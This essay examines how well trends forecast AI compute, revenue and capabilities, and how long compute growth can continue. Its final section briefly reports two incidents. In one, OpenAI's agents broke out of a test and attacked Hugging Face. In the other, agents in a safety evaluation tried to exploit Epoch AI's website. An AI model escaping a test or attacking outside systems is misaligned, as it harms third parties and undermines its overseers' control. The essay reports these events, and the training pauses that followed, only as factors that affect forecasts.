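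OpenAI itself expected its revenue to grow more slowly than the tripling trend. In the third quarter of 2025 it projected $13 billion for that calendar year, followed by growth of 2.3×, 2× and 1.6×, which leads to about $100 billion in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. Extending the tripling from the end of 2025 would instead give an annualised $540 billion by the end of 2028. Epoch AI found no precedent for even OpenAI's slower projection. Seven American companies had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in under ten years, but none had done so in less than seven, and their median growth was 1.3× a year. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in a single quarter from a base of $9 billion, so that history can be a poor guide. Forecasts of a company's revenue can differ several-fold depending on whether they extend its recent trend or use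 the record of comparable firms, and neither method has been reliable.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the expected price

Forecasters also use trends to judge whether a development is surprising. In January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on its earlier DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at only $5.576 million. In testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen explains that this figure is based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an estimated $2 each and covers the final pre-training run alone.

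In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about 4× a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so on this trend an equally good model should have cost three to four times less. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in compute, an estimate he considered generous to DeepSeek. V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, the actual saving was between 3.6× and 9×, so V3 was on the curve at best.

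The steps are sound, but the yearly rate, the factor of two and the undisclosed cost of Sonnet are Amodei's own judgements. At a rate of 2.5× a year, V3 should have been about five times cheaper, and a saving of 9× would have put DeepSeek well ahead of the trend. Anthropic was also a competitor of DeepSeek, and Amodei was writing in support of export controls on chips. His essay shows that V3's cost was compatible with a known trend, but the rate is too uncertain to rule out a real lead.

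In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes disputes Amodei's figure of 4× a year. Over the seven years that Amodei had worked mainly on Transformer language models, that rate would compound to about 16,000×, which Byrnes does not find credible. Amodei offered 4× as the current rate and thought progress had been slower before, but Byrnes replies that the total must still be at least 3,000×. He suspects that the 4× figure includes gains that forecasters already count as growth in compute.

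He gives two invented examples. In the first, a company connects more chips, and the added communication between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5× improvement in methods, but an outside forecaster has already counted the added chips as running at the usual 60%. In the second, the company buys chips that can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, and its engineers adapt the training method to use them, which cuts the price by 1.3×. That gain already appears in the chips' higher performance per dollar.

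Byrnes says he is still confused about what Amodei meant, but Amodei's wording supports part of the objection. Amodei writes that new hardware also shifts the curve, and that an earlier estimate of 1.68× a year left hardware out. If his 4× is a fall in cost that includes computing getting 1.3× to 1.5× cheaper each year, methods account for the remaining 2.7× to 3.1×. This is close to the 2.7× that Ho and colleagues found in 2024.

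The correction makes little difference to the argument about DeepSeek, which compares costs in dollars. It matters when someone multiplies the essay's 4× by the 5× annual growth in training compute. Effective compute would then seem to grow 20× a year, or 8,000-fold in three years. Dividing out the 1.4× for hardware leaves about 14× a year, or about 2,900-fold in three years.

### How far companies differ from the average

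Amodei says that every leading company regularly finds its own improvements, many worth about 1.2×, some 2× and a few 10×. If companies keep these to themselves, the industry's efficiency trend could be a poor guide to any one of them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured such differences across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and fitted

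$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the score after a correction for guessing and $C$ is training compute. The term $\delta$ captures what all developers gained between one period and another, $\nu$ is a company's usual advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains for the individual model. Dividing an effect by $\beta_c$ and raising 10 to that power turns it into a multiple of compute. For example, the last period has a $\delta$ of 0.692 and $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so methods shared across the field were worth $10^{0.692/0.789}$, or about 7.5 times as much compute, compared with the first period.

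The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so shared efficiency grew around 3.4× a year on average, near the usual estimates. The whole gain had appeared by the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024), with none afterwards. Among the ten major developers, the shared gain was only about 2.2×, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. On their formula's scale, the increase in compute accounted for 2.9 units of improvement, but the score rose by only 2.5. They could match the actual score only by treating GPT-4.5 as unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3 units.

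That inefficiency may come from an error in the data. The researchers had to rely on a third party's estimates for large closed models, and they entered GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's figure. With Epoch AI's estimate and the same coefficients, compute would account for about 1.9 units, or three quarters of the improvement, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear. Compute would still be the largest factor, and the researchers got the same broad result when they left out all the models with third-party estimates. But the main analysis excluded reasoning models, and the data end in March 2025, just before OpenAI trained a better model with less compute.

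The largest difference between developers, a factor of 61, separates the most efficient major developers, Microsoft and Nvidia, from a group of small ones, not from their leading rivals. DeepSeek's factor on the same scale is 2.3. Some of the difference probably comes from training small models with the help of large ones. For example, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15%, is a cut-down version of a larger model, and the compute listed for it seems to cover only the final stage.

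The estimates are nearly useless for the companies that forecasters care about most. OpenAI is estimated to be about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, but the standard error is so large that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain.

Models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. If those differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. With effective compute growing 14× a year, that equals six to seven months of progress. So a forecast based on a perfect industry trend and a model's exact training compute would still often be off by half a year or more. The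 sample includes many small and specialised models, and flagship models that a company has tested for months may vary less.

### Scoring whole forecasts

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives dates for enough of its figures that they can be scored for accuracy. In June 2025, a year after he published it, an audit on the forum LessWrong compared the figures with public data. Later data extend two of the comparisons.

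| Quantity | Forecast | Position in June 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025 | $300 billion | about $320 billion planned by four companies, not all of it for AI | |
| AI chips shipped in 2025 | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million expected | |
| Largest training cluster, mid-2025 | 300,000 H100s | 100,000 to 150,000 | about 550,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's two Memphis sites by the end of 2025 |
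| One company's AI revenue, early 2025 | $10 billion a year | Microsoft at $13 billion in January, OpenAI at $10 billion in June | |
| One company's AI revenue, end of 2025 | $20 billion to $40 billion a year | not yet due | OpenAI at over $20 billion |

The trends predicted industry totals most accurately. The largest single cluster was smaller than projected by a factor of two to three, although total chip supply was sufficient. The audit attributed this to the difficulty of connecting, cooling and powering so many chips in one place. By the end of 2025 xAI had largely closed that gap in installed chips, whether or not it used both sites for one training run. OpenAI's revenue was a few months behind the projection but reached the bottom of the next projected range on time. Revenue then fell behind again. Aschenbrenner had projected $100 billion a year for one company by the middle of 2026,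 but Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic was approaching $45 billion in May.

The audit also supported Aschenbrenner's forecasts of half an order of magnitude a year from training efficiency and a similar gain from unhobbling, but on much weaker evidence. For efficiency, it multiplied guesses at the gains from better optimisers, mixture-of-experts designs and better data to get a total of 3.5× to 10× since GPT-4. It spread this over 15 months to get 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. But GPT-4 had been out for 27 months by June 2025, and over that period the same gains come to 0.24 to 0.44 a year, below Aschenbrenner's figure. For unhobbling, the audit described its own method as heuristic and unrigorous, and its range of 0.2 to 0.9 a year is so wide that it barely tests a forecast of 0.5.

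Some of the numbers that looked more reliable were also doubtful. The audit counted Meta's Llama 4 among the training runs on more than 100,000 chips, but a commenter pointed out that Meta had used only 32,000. The electricity figures, at 2.3% to 2.9% of American demand, seemed close to the forecast of about 3%, but they included power for data centres that companies had not yet finished building.

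A later assessment, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), covers evidence up to May 2026 and finds that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. For instance, Aschenbrenner expected models to master the science questions of GPQA Diamond within a generation or two. The best score at the time was about 60%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has since reached 94.3%. Before either view was common, he also expected electricity to limit American data centres more than chips would, and models to gain from much longer reasoning.

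Aschenbrenner's political forecasts did much worse. He expected the US government to draw the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028 and to guard the technology more closely. In May 2026 the laboratories were still separate commercial rivals, and the government had loosened export controls, though some of those deadlines have not passed. Dubach reasonably concludes that narratives with specific dates work better for computing and energy than for political coalitions.

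Dubach's scoring is mostly qualitative, and its standard for success is sometimes low. For example, Dubach gives Aschenbrenner credit because the chipmaker AMD repeated a sales forecast he had cited, although repeating a forecast doesn't show that it was correct. Neither assessment could test the essay's main prediction, AGI by 2027.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how a fictional leading company automates AI research. Early in 2026 the group graded its own predictions. It reported that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen about 13 months late.

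## How long the growth of compute can continue

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both assume that AI companies will keep getting several times more computing power every year. A line fitted to past growth can't show what continued growth would require. Several researchers have instead estimated the supply of the main inputs, which are chips, electricity, data and money.

The compute in the largest training run is roughly the product of four factors:

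$$C = W \times s \times f \times T$$

Here $W$ is the computing power of all the world's AI chips, $s$ is the share one developer controls, $f$ is the fraction of its chips the developer puts into a single run, and $T$ is the length of the run. Only $W$ can keep growing for long, because $s$ and $f$ cannot exceed 100% and developers have economic reasons not to make runs much longer than nine months.

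New chip capacity has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year. Training compute has grown 5× a year, so the remaining 1.4× must come mostly from developers putting a larger share of the world's chips into one run. This split is rough because the figures cover different periods. If run length and the share of chips per run both stopped rising, training compute would grow only about 2.5× a year.

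### The leading companies' share of the world's chips

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. New chips take three to six months to install, so Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of them. With xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still less than half. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but around half of that serves its cloud business, and much of the rest runs things like recommendation systems.

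In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep outgrowing everyone else. Suppose they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world total triples. After $t$ years their share is

$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The result is sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates:

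| The two companies' growth | World growth | 20% share doubles after | Share reaches 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.8 years | 8.8 years |

The middle row of the table may now be the closest to reality. The world's installed compute tripled in 2025, but if sales of new capacity keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the total will slow to that rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Their computing power should grow faster than their spending because chips also improve, although rental prices rose about 30% in 2026, which offsets part of that gain. At the middle row's growth rates, the two companies would be using every chip in the world by mid-2029. They would reach a limit sooner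 than that, because Google, Meta and other companies won't give up all their chips.

Epoch AI warns that a couple of years of data aren't enough to establish a stable trend. Much of the remaining capacity is also already committed under long contracts. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another.

New chip capacity grew about 6× in 2023. Its growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

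### What it would cost to keep the pace

Once the leading companies hold most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as total production. The computing power AI chips deliver per dollar grows 1.3× to 1.5× a year, so sustaining 4× annual growth in computing power would require capital spending to grow roughly 2.7× to 3.1× a year.

Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the few companies that own most of the largest data centres, has been growing about 1.7× a year. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. If the trend continues, spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Because chip performance per dollar also improves 1.49× a year, the computing capacity this spending buys should grow about 2.5× a year, which roughly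 matches the present growth in new capacity.

A trillion dollars is almost 1% of world output. If spending reached that level in 2027 and then grew 2.7× a year, it would be about $20 trillion in 2030, a little under a fifth of what the world now produces. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Even at the present growth rate of 1.7× a year, spending would reach about $5 trillion in 2030, so growth in compute could fall below even 2.5× a year.

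The hyperscalers have so far paid for most of the growth in compute out of their own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need money from lenders and investors, who may want to see returns first.

There are reasons to expect that companies will be able to fund further growth in compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that companies can't buy enough compute to meet demand even at record levels of spending. Wages worldwide also total about $60 trillion a year, so an AI system that could do a good part of that work would justify investing trillions of dollars. The financial limit therefore depends on how useful AI becomes, which is what many forecasters wanted to predict from compute.

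If spending stopped rising, compute would keep growing for some years. Suppose the total computing power of the world's chips has been growing 2.5× a year, and spending then stays flat while chips continue to improve by 1.49× a year. Ignoring retired chips, the total would still grow about 1.9× in the first year and 1.7× in the second, and then slow towards 1.5× a year.

### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

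Longer runs are a cheap way to use more compute, because a developer gets more out of the same chips. Epoch AI measured the trend in 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found growth of 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.3× to 1.5×. It credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. (At the more recent rates the share is smaller. On a logarithmic scale, 1.4× is about a fifth of 5×.)

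The limit comes from the cost of starting early. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can begin now with today's methods and chips, or wait and begin with better ones. If methods and chips together improve at a logarithmic rate $g$, a run of length $T$ that ends on that date yields effective compute proportional to

$$T\,e^{-gT}$$

The first factor rises with a longer run, while the second falls because the run started with older technology. Their product is greatest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, so $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.40$. The best run length is therefore about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's figure of 8.6 months. On the current trend, leading developers would reach runs of this length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

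The best length for a training run also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. It would be under six months if they improved 6× a year, and about 16 months if they improved 1.6× a year. A slowdown in research would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, which would partly offset the slowdown.

If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, either by building large data centres faster or by spreading one run over several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

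Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. That pace may be hard to sustain. The largest known site has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's planned Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens by then, the record will have grown only about 2.2× a year.

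### Power, chips and data through 2030

The most thorough study of physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. For each constraint, Epoch projected the total supply in 2030, estimated how much one developer could get, and worked out the largest training run that share would allow. It concluded that a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

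| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

When the study was published, growth of 4× a year would have led to 2×10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The largest training runs have since grown faster than that. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and from there growth of only 3.3× a year would reach 2×10²⁹ by mid-2030. Growth of 5× a year would reach about 1.6×10³⁰, near the top of the study's range for what the power supply would allow. The study therefore supports several more years of fast growth, but not at the full recent rate.

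Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first constraint. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which drew about 27 megawatts including cooling. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, shorter number formats to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would then rise only about 200-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that one American company might be able to draw 8 gigawatts across its sites, with a range from 2 to 45.

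Supply has grown faster than they assumed. Based on utilities' plans, they projected about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States by 2030. OpenAI alone now forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Power use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts in 2027, it would therefore have about 4 for training, which is two-thirds of the 2030 requirement, three years early. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that AI chips worldwide needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

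Powering a large training run, including building new power stations, would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, according to the 2024 study. Delays are harder to overcome by spending more. A gas plant can be built in under two years, but new plants in the United States have waited about five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines take about ten years to complete.

**Chips and memory.** An AI chip consists of processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers join in a step called advanced packaging. The 2024 study named packaging and memory as the main obstacles, because AI chips used only a small part of the capacity for making processors. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that was correct for 2025.

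The researchers expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each year's new chips to be 44% faster than the last. Computing power would then grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year, and the observed rate of 2.5× is in the upper half of that range. They estimated that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one company can get a fifth of the world's chips, the world needs 100 million. About 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, and if that total grows 2.5× a year, it will pass 100 million during 2027. The chips for such a run could therefore exist well before 2030, though a company would have to divert them from serving paying customers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for running models was growing much faster than the supply of compute.

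**Data.** Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, over 30 times the largest known training set of 2024. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 30 times the data would also be 30 times as large. Training it would take 900 times the compute, or up to 8×10²⁸ FLOP. Using images and video would raise this limit by an uncertain amount.

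The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that text will run out much sooner. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts designs, and the essay suggests these may learn best from about 240 tokens for each parameter in use at a time. By the $6ND$ formula, 500 trillion tokens would then support a run of only about 6×10²⁷ FLOP. The essay also suggests that repeating the text five times does little harm, which would raise the limit to 1.6×10²⁹ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure for 2030. The ratio of 240 is an extrapolation from smaller models, so the data limit could be off by a factor of ten either way.

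Developers can also use existing models to generate training text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that producing good enough data this way would take about as much compute as the training itself. A data shortage would then halve the value of each unit of compute but wouldn't stop growth. Like reinforcement learning, training on generated text works best in mathematics and programming.

Adding chips can't speed up training without limit, because a model must finish one round of adjustments to its parameters before starting the next. This constraint only matters for training runs well beyond 2×10²⁹ FLOP.

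### Longer waits between investments

Growth could slow before it reaches any of these ceilings, because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates that renting chips takes almost no time and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors will want to see what one expansion earns before paying for the next, and each tenfold expansion makes them wait about a year longer. The essay therefore projects a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035 instead of about 2030.

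The estimate is uncertain. Elsewhere the same essay gives the added delay as eight months, and xAI built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days. Spending growth has also sped up so far. The essay put growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 2.2× a year, but OpenAI plans to spend three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. This suggests that investors are less cautious than the essay assumes, though it doesn't refute the argument, because companies signed many of the relevant contracts before the wait became long.

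### Two earlier predictions that growth would end

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long anyone could afford the growth rate OpenAI had just published, a doubling about every 3.5 months. He assumed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that computing would get ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company that could spend $20 billion on one experiment could afford to keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the US government, spending 1% of national output, or $200 billion, could do so for 5 to 6 years. If specialised chips cut costs by a further factor of a thousand, the trend might continue for ten years.

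Carey was right that this trend couldn't last, but it ended before anyone reached his ceilings. By his figures, the largest training run should have used about 6×10²⁸ FLOP by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, some 3,000 times what GPT-4 used. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told Congress that the trend would continue for five more years, which Carey called bold. The trend didn't last that long, but compute kept growing at 4× to 5× a year. Carey's private spending limit now looks low, since the hyperscalers spent $156 billion in a single quarter of 2026, though on whole data centres rather than one experiment.

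In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar calculation in *AI and Compute*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They found that if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, by June 2026 one training run would cost more than US GDP. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out even earlier, since by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

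Lohn and Musser assumed that 35 million such chips reached data centres each year. That was probably about ten times too many, since Nvidia shipped 2.6 million in 2022. The mistake hardly matters, because at that growth rate compute grows tenfold in only 11 months.

They also noticed that the largest models since 2020 had fallen below the line, and suspected that the slowdown had already begun. They therefore concluded that progress would come far more from efficiency than from massive increases in compute. That part of the forecast fared worse, as training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. They had described $2 billion as a very high price for a training run, but within reach of a nation-state. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

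Both calculations correctly showed that a particular growth rate could not last, but neither provided a way to predict the rate that would replace it. Epoch AI's calculation about market share has the same limitation. It gives good reason to think that OpenAI and Anthropic can't grow 4× a year into the 2030s without an economic transformation, but little basis for predicting whether they will then grow 3× or 1.5× a year.

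### What slower growth would do to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect on METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that training efficiency improves through experiments which themselves need compute. If $Y$ is the horizon and $R$ the compute a company uses for research and training together, the model reduces to

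$$\text{growth rate of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth rate of } R$$

where $\gamma$ is the direct effect of training compute and $\lambda/\beta$ is how much extra efficiency comes from extra experiments. The growth rates are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, say from 4× to 2× a year, growth in the horizon halves too, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

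They checked the direct effect of compute in two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, a tenfold increase in compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long ($\gamma$ = 0.454), and this ratio was fairly steady over four orders of magnitude of compute. They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The formula gives a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years.

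Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. For example, going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That is two years if each doubling takes 7 months, and four years if each takes 14. A horizon ten times longer than that would be delayed by about another two years.

The forecast could be too optimistic. The largest models in both families did slightly worse than a straight line would predict, partly because Meta had trained small and large models on the same data. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed diminishing returns to match this shortfall, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, as halving compute growth then slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

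A more serious problem is that the model fits recent data poorly. It implies that time horizons grow faster only when compute does, but the horizons METR measures have grown faster since 2024 without a matching acceleration in training compute. If one invention, probably reasoning training, could raise the growth rate without faster compute growth, another could do so during a compute slowdown.

The model also assumes that AI systems can't speed up research by doing researchers' work. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance compute shortages wouldn't prevent this. But if most efficiency gains depend on scale, as the retraining experiments suggest, Whitfill and colleagues are right about the direction of the effect, though the number of years is much less certain.

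### Pauses in training

Companies can also fall below the trend by choosing to pause training. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused tool-use training for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

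Pauses of a few weeks barely affect a long-run trend. At 5× a year, training compute grows about 6% in two weeks, which is much smaller than the possible error in outsiders' estimates for a single model, which can be wrong by a factor of two. A six-month pause would leave a developer a factor of 2.2 below the trend, but it could still catch up if it kept buying chips. Anthropic apparently kept buying them, since it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

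By 17 November Epoch AI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The September pause therefore didn't hold up a successor for long, though the test doesn't show when OpenAI trained the model or whether the company has lifted every restriction. More pauses are possible. In October, AI agents in another organisation's safety evaluation tried to exploit Epoch AI's website. A forecaster can estimate chip supply from factory plans and orders, but has no similar data on how often companies will pause or for how long.
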